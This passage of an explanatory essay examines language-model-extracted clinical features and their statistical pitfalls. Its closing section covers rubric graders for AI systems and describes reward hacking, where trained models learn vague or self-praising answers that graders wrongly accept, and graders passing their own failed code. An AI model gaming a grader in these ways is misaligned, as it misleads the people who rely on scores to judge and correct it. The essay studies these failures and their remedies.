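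If all three hold, the model is readable only if the answers match what the experts meant, which nobody has confirmed. McInerney and colleagues largely agree. They write that the interpretability of such a model depends on how well the two match, and that developers generally can't verify this easily.

### Objections to the premises

A feature doesn't have to be perfectly faithful for its coefficient to be informative. If it did, hardly any medical statistics would be informative, because hospital coders omit diagnoses and clinicians make mistakes when they copy from charts. How much error is tolerable depends on its pattern. If the wrong answers are unrelated to the outcome, they usually pull the coefficient toward zero, so a reader gets the right sign but underestimates the effect. If they are related to the outcome, the coefficient can be too large or have the wrong sign. A reader without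 labels to check the answers against doesn't know which case applies.

A language model that has read many kinds of clinical text accurately might not need checking on every feature, just as hospitals trust a radiologist's reports without testing the radiologist on each sign. That seems reasonable for a question about pacemakers, but accuracy varies a lot between questions. In the brain study by Benara and colleagues, models that did well on average were close to guessing on whether a text was about math research. A developer could perhaps test each kind of question instead of each question, but would then have to decide which kind a new question belongs to. That is hardest for a question like the one about the Shmoo sign, which resembles few questions that anyone has tested.

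People trust many instruments because their results make sense and lead to good predictions. Such indirect evidence should raise confidence in a feature's faithfulness somewhat, but leakage and medically plausible errors can produce the same evidence from unfaithful features. The most convincing indirect check is to read some randomly chosen reports and see whether the answers are right. Doing so creates reference labels, so this check supports the claim that only labels can establish faithfulness more than it undermines it.

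A weaker version of the argument therefore holds. Unchecked features have some value, but readers don't know how far they can rely on the coefficients, and the errors could be large.

### How errors change a coefficient

Suppose 2% of 10,000 reports describe Kerley B lines, and the answering model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It answers yes for 180 of the 200 reports that describe the lines and for 490 of the 9,800 that don't. Only 180 of its 670 yes answers (27%) are right.

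Now suppose that half of the patients with Kerley B lines have edema, compared with 10% of the others. With correct answers, a logistic regression on this one feature would have a coefficient of

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 2.20$$

With the model's answers, the "yes" group contains 90 patients with edema who have the lines and 49 who don't. That makes 139 out of 670, or 21%. In the "no" group, 941 out of 9,330 have edema, or 10%. The coefficient falls to

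$$\ln\frac{139}{531} - \ln\frac{941}{8389} = 0.85$$

A clinician who read this coefficient would conclude that Kerley B lines multiply the odds of edema by 2.3. The real figure is 9.

This calculation assumes that, among patients with the same true answer, wrong answers are equally common in those with and without edema. The table shows what happens if they aren't.

| Wrong answers | Sensitivity / specificity | Edema after a yes | Edema after a no | Coefficient |
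|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 50% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Unrelated to edema | 90% / 95% | 21% | 10% | 0.85 |
| False yes answers mostly in patients with edema | 90% / 95% | 72% | 6% | 3.62 |
| False yes answers only in patients without edema | 90% / 90% | 8% | 11% | −0.41 |

The coefficient is 3.62 if 392 of the 490 false yes answers are for patients with edema. This pattern of errors is a form of leakage. The coefficient becomes negative in this example only if the model makes more errors. It might overlook the "no" in "no Kerley B lines", a phrase that radiologists may well use mainly when the lungs look clear.

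The models behind the coefficients of 0.85 and 3.62 have the same sensitivity, specificity and precision, so a standard accuracy report wouldn't distinguish them. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, makes a similar point about Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as death. Two extraction systems with identical recall, precision and F1 can bias its coefficients by different amounts, even if neither system's errors are related to the outcome, because errors in several variables interact.

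Sondhi also simulated studies of 1,500 patients with four extracted variables, whose errors tended to occur together. For a yes/no variable that was right 76% of the time, the coefficient shrank by about half, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 3.8% of the simulations. The coefficient for one continuous variable had almost no bias even though the variable's extraction was far from perfect, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how biased a coefficient will be.

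Statisticians have studied the same problem in regressions where a classifier's labels are the outcome rather than an input. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) reviewed communication research that used automated classifiers and found that most of it ignored this bias.

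An unfaithful feature can also distort the coefficients of faithful ones. If the answers about pleural effusion are accurate but those about Kerley B lines are poor, and the two findings often occur together, the effusion coefficient will include part of the effect of the lines. The coefficient can therefore be misleading even if the effusion answers have been checked.

### A wrong answer, a wrong weight or a wrong belief

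When a coefficient contradicts an expert's expectation, McInerney and colleagues consider three possible causes. The answering model may have got the feature wrong, the data may contain a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere, or the expert may have been mistaken, which they think is less likely.

Each cause calls for a different response. If the answers are wrong, the developer should write a clearer question or use a better answering model. If the correlation won't hold elsewhere, the developer can change or remove the weight, as the pneumonia team could do for asthma. If the expert was mistaken, the developer should leave the model alone, and the expert has learned something about medicine or about how colleagues write reports.

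Without labels, a developer has to guess why a feature has the weight it does. The negative weight on apical lucency in CHiLL's atelectasis model, for example, could come from radiologists' reporting habits or from poor extraction. Deleting the feature would be sensible if the extracted answers are wrong, but otherwise it would discard accurate information about how these reports are written. Labels would at least show whether the answers are wrong, and if they aren't, a clinician could investigate other causes.

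### Corrections that make predictions worse

Readable features are attractive partly because an expert can correct them. In the knee X-ray study by Koh and colleagues, replacing predicted concepts with a radiologist's values usually improved the final prediction. Such corrections can fail if the model has learned to use wrong answers.

The model with the coefficient of 3.62 predicts a 72% risk of edema after a yes and a 6% risk after a no. When a radiologist reads the reports and corrects all 490 false yes answers to no, the predicted risk for these patients falls from 72% to 6%, but 392 of them (80%) have edema. The corrections removed information about edema that the false answers contained.

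Even without leakage, corrections can also do harm if the expert makes only some of them. The edema model worked by hand earlier had a constant of −2.0 and coefficients of 0.8 for an enlarged heart and 1.1 for an effusion. Suppose a patient has an effusion and a normal heart, but the answering model reports an enlarged heart and no effusion.

| Answers used | z | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | −1.2 | 23% |
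| Only the heart corrected | −2.0 | 12% |
| Both correct | −0.9 | 29% |

The two errors nearly cancel, so correcting only one moves the prediction further from what the model would predict with correct answers. This matters because a busy clinician won't check all 105 answers for each patient.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, used photographs of birds to measure how often correcting a model's concepts increases its error. Their models predicted the species from 50 named concepts and some additional unnamed values. The researchers corrected the named concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded whether the average error ever rose above its starting level.

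The researchers first trained models to predict well once all 50 concepts were correct. Correcting everything then helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the error rose above its starting level at some point. These increases were mostly modest. The worst one in each model averaged 0.0054 on their scale, about a quarter of the average harm from full correction in models without this training. When they added a penalty for any single correction that raised the error, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4% and the worst increase to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

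These figures come from image models that also use unnamed values, which CHiLL does not have. However, the harm was greater when the named concepts covered less of what mattered for the prediction, and CHiLL's 105 questions clearly left out useful information. CHiLL's developers also cannot use the remedy, because both kinds of training require the true value of every concept for each training example.

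### New hospitals, model updates and patient groups

A coefficient fitted to imperfect answers depends on how common the errors are. In the first example with errors, the model estimated that 21% of patients with a yes have edema. Suppose a second hospital has sicker patients, and 20% of its reports describe Kerley B lines. The lines still raise the risk of edema from 10% to 50%, and the answering model still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. At this hospital, 82% of the yes answers are right, so 43% of patients with a yes have edema, but the model still predicts 21%. With faithful features, it would have predicted the right risk at both hospitals.

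Even a more accurate answering model can cause this problem. If an update raises specificity from 95% to 99% at the first hospital, 36% of patients with a yes answer will have edema, but the old coefficients will still give 21%. The AUROC would rise slightly, so a team that monitored only the AUROC would see an improvement. Comparing predicted risks with outcomes would reveal the error once enough outcomes were known, but wouldn't show which of the 105 features had changed. Relabelling a small fixed set of reports after every update would identify the changed features.

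There is good evidence that the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion, judged against human labels, for about 31% of the hypotheses. In 68.3% of the cases where human labels showed a real difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed it. More accurate models did better, so these figures would probably be lower with late-2026 models. The study used the labels as outcomes rather than features, so the 31% isn't an estimate for coefficients on expert questions.

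The gap between HACHI's two campuses shows that a single overall score can hide poor performance for one group of patients. Unequal extraction errors could also produce such a gap. Suppose specificity is 99% for patients from one clinic and 90% for an equal number from another clinic with a different report template. Among patients whose answer is yes, 36% at the first clinic and 16% at the second have edema. A model trained on both would predict 20% for all of them, underestimating the risk at the first clinic by almost half. A developer could find this error by labelling reports from both clinics, but CHiLL's 50 labelled reports would be far too few to compare groups on a rare finding.

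### Trust in plausible explanations

McInerney and colleagues say CHiLL is far from ready to deploy. They fear that clinicians will make wrong assumptions about the features even after a warning. They also say such a model may reinforce clinicians' biases because it learns from data that clinicians produced. These concerns are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test how clinicians react to the model.

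A readable model might earn more unwarranted trust than an opaque one, because a display that lists "Kerley B lines" and "enlarged heart" looks like a summary of what the radiologist wrote, while a bare risk score of 62% does not. Wrong features are most convincing when they are the ones a doctor would expect. To measure how much this matters, researchers could insert false but plausible features into some explanations and count how often clinicians accept the prediction, with and without the report in front of them.

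In the bowel disease study by Neuse and colleagues, clinicians were more accurate when they corrected a language model's draft than when they worked by hand, which gives some reason for optimism. But their task was to check the entries, and a doctor who glances at an explanation during a ward round may check less carefully. Showing the sentence each yes is based on would make checking easier, although there would be no sentence to show for a finding the model missed.

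### When unfaithful features are good enough

Many predictions are useful even if nobody reads the model's coefficients. A hospital that wants to phone the 50 discharged patients most likely to return needs a good ranking, and it can check the ranking within 30 days. If a feature named for coronary disease actually measures general frailty, the calls still go to the right people. The faithfulness of the features doesn't matter for this kind of use, as long as the hospital keeps monitoring the results and nobody treats the feature names as explanations.

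Accepting the defence means giving up the main reason for choosing expert questions. A hospital that only wants a ranking should also consider word counts, a fine-tuned model or asking a current language model directly. Expert questions might still be the better choice when there are few patients with known outcomes to train on, but they would have to be more accurate than the alternatives.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, offers a more ambitious defence, which is that leakage can be compatible with readable concepts. Named concepts almost never cover everything that matters for a prediction. A model that uses them strictly will therefore be inaccurate, and people will not want to use it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The first, *sufficiency*, is that the model's additional values $R$ capture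 what the true concepts $C$ leave out:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $Y$ is the target, and $X$ is the input. The other condition, *localization*, is that the model's information about each concept is contained in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept.

The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 concepts in a set of bird photographs. A strict model identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%, and it detected the named concepts almost as well as the strict model (average AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939). The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts, about the same overlap as between two strict models trained separately. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial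 explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model.

This is convincing for models that keep leaked information separate from the named concepts and whose developers have concept labels. Training the accurate model required these labels, as did showing that its named concepts remained accurate. CHiLL has neither the labels nor a separate place for other information, so any leaked information ends up in a column with a clinical name. A developer could add such a place, for example a column with the answering model's direct prediction of the outcome. Readers would then see how much of each prediction came from outside the questions, although the named columns might still leak.

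Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn shortcuts that fail on new data, but leaves this concern out of the defence because it applies to neural networks in general. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly, correcting the concepts can increase the error by any amount. This can happen because the final stage of the model may never have been trained on the corrected concepts together with the unchanged additional values.

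Developers who want less leakage can use hard answers, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. Sinha and Zhang write in their survey that hard values leak more than soft ones, but they attribute this claim to a 2021 paper that Espinosa Zarlenga cites as evidence that soft values leak.

### What a few labels buy back

A random sample of labelled reports can correct many statistics that come from unfaithful answers. The simplest case is prevalence. The answering model says yes for 6.7% of the 10,000 reports in the example. Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds Kerley B lines in 22, while the model says yes for 70 of the same 1,000. The model's figure is 4.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the reports is 6.7 − 4.8 = 1.9%. This is the basic idea of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced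 in 2023:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} (y_i - a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's answer and $y_i$ the radiologist's. The first term uses all $N$ reports, and the second uses the $n$ labelled ones to remove the average error.

*Design-based supervised learning*, the method of Egami and colleagues, applies a similar correction to each document:

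$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

A small model trained on the labelled documents predicts the expert's label from the language model's answer and any other information, and $\hat{g}_i$ is its prediction. $R_i$ is 1 if the expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting it for labelling. Suppose $\hat{g}_i$ is 0.27 for reports where the language model answers yes, and the radiologist labels one report in ten. An unlabelled report with a yes gets 0.27. A labelled one gets 0.27 + 0.73/0.1 = 7.57 if the lines are there and 0.27 − 0.27/0.1 = −2.43 if they aren't. These values make no sense for a single patient, but their average is right, and using them as the outcome in a regression gives approximately unbiased coefficients.

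Egami and colleagues designed their method for outcomes that come from text. CHiLL's answers are inputs, a case that Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover with an estimator they call Predict-Then-Debias. The developer fits the same regression three times:

$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\hat\theta_{\text{labelled}} - \hat\gamma_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

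The two $\hat\gamma$ terms are coefficients based on the model's answers, and $\hat\theta_{\text{labelled}}$ is the coefficient based on the expert's. Suppose the 9,000 unlabelled reports give 0.85, and the 1,000 labelled ones give 1.10 with the model's answers and 2.60 with the radiologist's. The corrected coefficient is 0.85 + (2.60 − 1.10) = 2.35, which is closer to the true 2.20 than the 2.60 from the radiologist's labels alone. By chance, the link with edema was unusually strong in the labelled sample under both sets of answers, so subtracting one coefficient from the other removed part of the chance error.

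The gain in precision is moderate when the answers are poor. In this example, the standard error falls from about 0.46 with the labels alone to 0.39 by the usual large-sample formula, as if the radiologist had labelled 1,400 reports instead of 1,000. Kluger and colleagues also describe a version that gives the model's answers less weight when they are less useful. In large samples, its intervals are no wider than those from the labels alone, however bad the answers are.

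These methods don't assume that the errors are random or unrelated to the outcome, so they work even with leakage. They do assume that the developer chose the labelled reports at random, with known probabilities above zero, from the same population as the rest, so a second hospital needs its own labels. They also assume that the expert's labels are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this last assumption by correcting twice. For CHiLL, two trainees could label the sample, and the radiologist who wrote the question could make the final decision on a random subset, drawn more heavily from the reports on which the trainees disagreed. The radiologist's decisions would correct the trainees' labels, which would then correct the model's answers. In the paper's experiments, correcting twice reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using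 the final decisions alone, when the other labels were informative.

Sondhi's correction can be used when a researcher has only the extracted features and a summary of their accuracy, provided the summary describes how the true values relate to the extracted ones. It assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so it does not apply when there is leakage. It is also accurate only when extraction is good. A correction of the same type would turn the coefficient of 0.85 into about 3.2, well above the true 2.20.

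Keeping the model's probabilities seems to help once there are human labels to correct them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared probabilities with hard answers from three recent models on three sets of social science texts. Probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in only five of nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine when corrected with either prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities was also more accurate than human labels alone every time, while prediction-powered inference was sometimes less accurate than human labels alone. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected rate but raised the share of real effects that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points.

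The number of labels to collect depends mainly on how rare the finding is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of the documents. In this example, 5% would be 500 reports, about ten of which would have Kerley B lines. The number of features also matters, because the developer has to fit the whole regression on the labelled reports. This is feasible for a model with five questions, like HACHI's, but not for CHiLL's 105 features and 50 labelled reports.

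Correcting the coefficient also doesn't correct the language model's answers for individual patients. A model that used the corrected coefficient of 2.20 with those answers would predict a 50% risk of edema after every yes, although only 21% of those patients have it. The hospital should keep the uncorrected 0.85 for automatic predictions. The corrected coefficient is for people who want to know how strongly Kerley B lines are linked to edema, or who have checked the report themselves.

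## Expert-written criteria for grading and training AI systems

The same method applies to text that AI systems write. An expert writes criteria for a good response as yes/no questions, and a language model called a *grader* answers them for each response. The score is a weighted sum of the answers. Developers use these scores to compare AI systems, or as a *reward*, the number a system is trained to increase. Here too, most criteria lack reference labels.

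### Early versions

Developers have often trained chatbots with a *preference model*, which reads a response and outputs one number predicting how much people would like it. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) built that number from 13 features that people can understand, such as factuality, readability and being too long. A prompted language model scored every response on each feature. A logistic regression then learned the features' coefficients from people's choices between pairs of responses, using the differences between the two responses' scores as inputs.

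This is close to CHiLL's design, except that the researchers chose general qualities and no domain specialist was involved. They also tested selecting responses for a high score. With 16 candidates per request, the readable model's top choice beat a random candidate 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary preference model built on the same language model. On a second dataset the figures were only 58% and 56%. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the responses.

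OpenAI used a similar design as a training reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke a written policy into yes/no *propositions*, such as whether the response contains a short apology or judgmental language. The grader's probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave each proposition a value, much as in CHiLL. Some further features combined these values into the probability that a response was, for example, "ideal". The total reward added a linear model to an ordinary preference model's score:

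$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight. To fit the weights, the team generated sets of four responses whose correct order followed from the policy, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a response with forbidden content. For each pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the fitting procedure minimized

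$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

If a polite refusal has a reward of 2.0 and a judgmental one has a reward of 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero when the polite refusal's reward is at least 1 higher.

The team also labelled 518 responses by hand and revised the grader's prompts until its answers matched these labels well. That is ten times as many documents as CHiLL's radiologist labelled, but the labels covered far fewer questions. Average accuracy ranged from 44% with the smallest grader to 94% with the largest. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the team used the same labels to revise the prompts.

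In a human evaluation, the chatbot trained this way avoided unsafe content in 97% of cases and over-refusal in 97%. A chatbot trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases and over-refusal in 85%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues caution that the method suits behavior that is easy to judge, and that explicit rules for a good essay would be much harder to write.

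### HealthBench and the check on its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades medical advice from AI systems using criteria written by doctors. It involved 262 physicians and contains 5,000 conversations with 48,562 different criteria, most of them written for a single conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes an error. A response's score is the sum of points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

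Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8, and the grader decides that the response meets the first and the last. The score is (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. If the grader was wrong about the last criterion, the score should have been 67%. CHiLL's fitted coefficients can partly adjust to wrong answers, but these weights are fixed, so every wrong answer changes the score by the criterion's full weight.

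OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments for this comparison. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. Physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

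For the 34 criteria, this is a far better check than CHiLL's, with almost 900 cases per criterion on average. But they make up only 0.07% of the 48,562 criteria. They account for a larger share of the grader's answers because they recur, but the comparison doesn't measure accuracy on the criteria written for one conversation. Those could be easier to grade, such as whether a response names a certain drug, or harder, such as whether its explanation of a rare side effect is right.

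In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had pairs of physicians judge responses against the case-specific criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments (kappa 0.51), close to the 77.5% for the consensus criteria, so the case-specific criteria don't seem to be easier for doctors to judge. The 75.6% measures agreement between doctors, not the accuracy of OpenAI's grader.

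Rewording the criteria may not do much to reduce disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the variation depended on the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

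A grader can also apply a bad criterion correctly. *Position* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,135 criteria from a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. A criterion that is right in one country can be wrong in another. When Hisada and colleagues compared criteria that were only translated with properly adapted ones, the grader's answer changed for 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading. The ranking of 18 AI systems still stayed much the same, so a stable ranking is weak evidence about the grader's individual answers.

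### How reliable graders are in 2026

The best LLM graders now match people on criteria that have a clear answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected human labels for 2,458 pairs of an AI output and a criterion, and scored graders by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best grader reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding work, compared with human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%. However, the researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

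Graders are less accurate on medical criteria that require more judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested five inexpensive graders from 2026 on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The graders matched the physicians' majority answer 70% to 80% of the time. Perfect agreement isn't realistic on these criteria, because more than one answer is sometimes defensible.

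The graders also made the same mistakes. One grader, Jev, outputs only probabilities. On its most confident errors, the ordinary language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts across the study's nine sets of outputs. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 50%. Some of these errors may be faults in the human labels, but the overlap is large enough that agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right.

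A highly accurate grader can also favor its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested graders on coding problems where automatic tests determine whether a program works. GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 graders, with 97% of its judgments correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failed code when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. On HealthBench, graders' preference for their own responses shifted scores by up to 10 points.

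Stable verdicts don't guarantee accurate grading either. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and asked seven graders whether each claim went beyond its evidence. At a matched setting, the graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim more certain, such as removing a "may".

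These results are a reason to check each criterion separately, as with CHiLL's features. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends this for medical grading and cites a comparison in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

Language models can both write and apply criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a language model each wrote criteria for the same cases, and each set was used to rank ten outputs of a clinical AI tool. In the first four experiments, the rankings from two clinicians' criteria agreed better with each other than with the ranking from the model's criteria. In the last three, the model's ranking agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. These later results support using model-written criteria to rank outputs, but a criterion that ranks existing outputs well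 may still be easy to exploit in training.

### Why training makes grader errors worse

A radiologist's report is finished before the answering model reads it, so the model's answers can't change it, but in training the grader's answers affect what the trained model writes later. A common training method samples several responses to the same request, grades them all and makes the above-average ones more likely in future. If the grader wrongly accepts a certain kind of response, training produces more of that kind.

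Suppose a criterion requires a response to advise seeing a doctor within 24 hours, but the grader also accepts "see a doctor soon", which is easier to fit into any answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that meet the criterion | 30 | 30 |
| Vague responses that the grader wrongly accepts | 7 | 65 |
| Responses that the grader correctly rejects | 63 | 5 |
| Share that the grader accepts | 37% | 95% |
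| Grader's specificity | 63/70 = 90% | 5/70 = 7% |

The score rises from 37% to 95%, although no more responses give the right advice. The grader stays the same, but its specificity falls sharply because the mix of responses changes. An accuracy check done before training would therefore be badly out of date by the end.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the grader's newly accepted criteria that three frontier models all rejected.

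| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The three frontier models can be wrong too, but HealthBench showed the same pattern. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weak grader and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while it was still rising at the end with the stronger grader. The wrongly accepted responses often met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or just touched on the right topic. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many.

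Even correct grading didn't ensure better responses. The same three frontier models compared medical responses from before and after training with the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded a response for containing something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. The imbalance is milder in HealthBench's expert-written criteria, where the figure is 76%.

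A language model wrote the training criteria in that study. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a small model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. They deliberately biased the reward by adding 0.5 when a response had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. With the bonus for self-praise, its score fell to 36.1. A bonus for an unusual output format had no such effect, apparently because the model rarely produced that format and so never learned that it earned the bonus. The experiment shows that good criteria don't protect against a biased grader, but because these biases were artificial and large, it doesn't show how much harm a typical grader does.

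### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is a better grader, which greatly reduced the problem for Mahmoud and colleagues but didn't remove it. Better graders can be expensive to use in training, because every sampled response needs a grade. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that their stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with. Another remedy is to combine several graders. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

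Yang and colleagues instead remove a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the score. All responses to the same request are still graded on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. But the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without the change.

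Another option is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses while it could see the criteria, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without them. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The measure needs no second grader, but it can't reveal a fault in the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty criteria before training and presents it as a complement to methods that act during training.

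None of these remedies requires new expert labels, but a few labels would be especially useful here. The correction methods that work for CHiLL's features need a random sample from the same population as the other documents, but each stage of training produces a new population of responses. At each stage, physicians could review 100 randomly chosen answers that the grader has newly begun to accept. This would estimate the share that are wrong to within about 10 percentage points, enough to detect a rise like the one from 39% to 65%.
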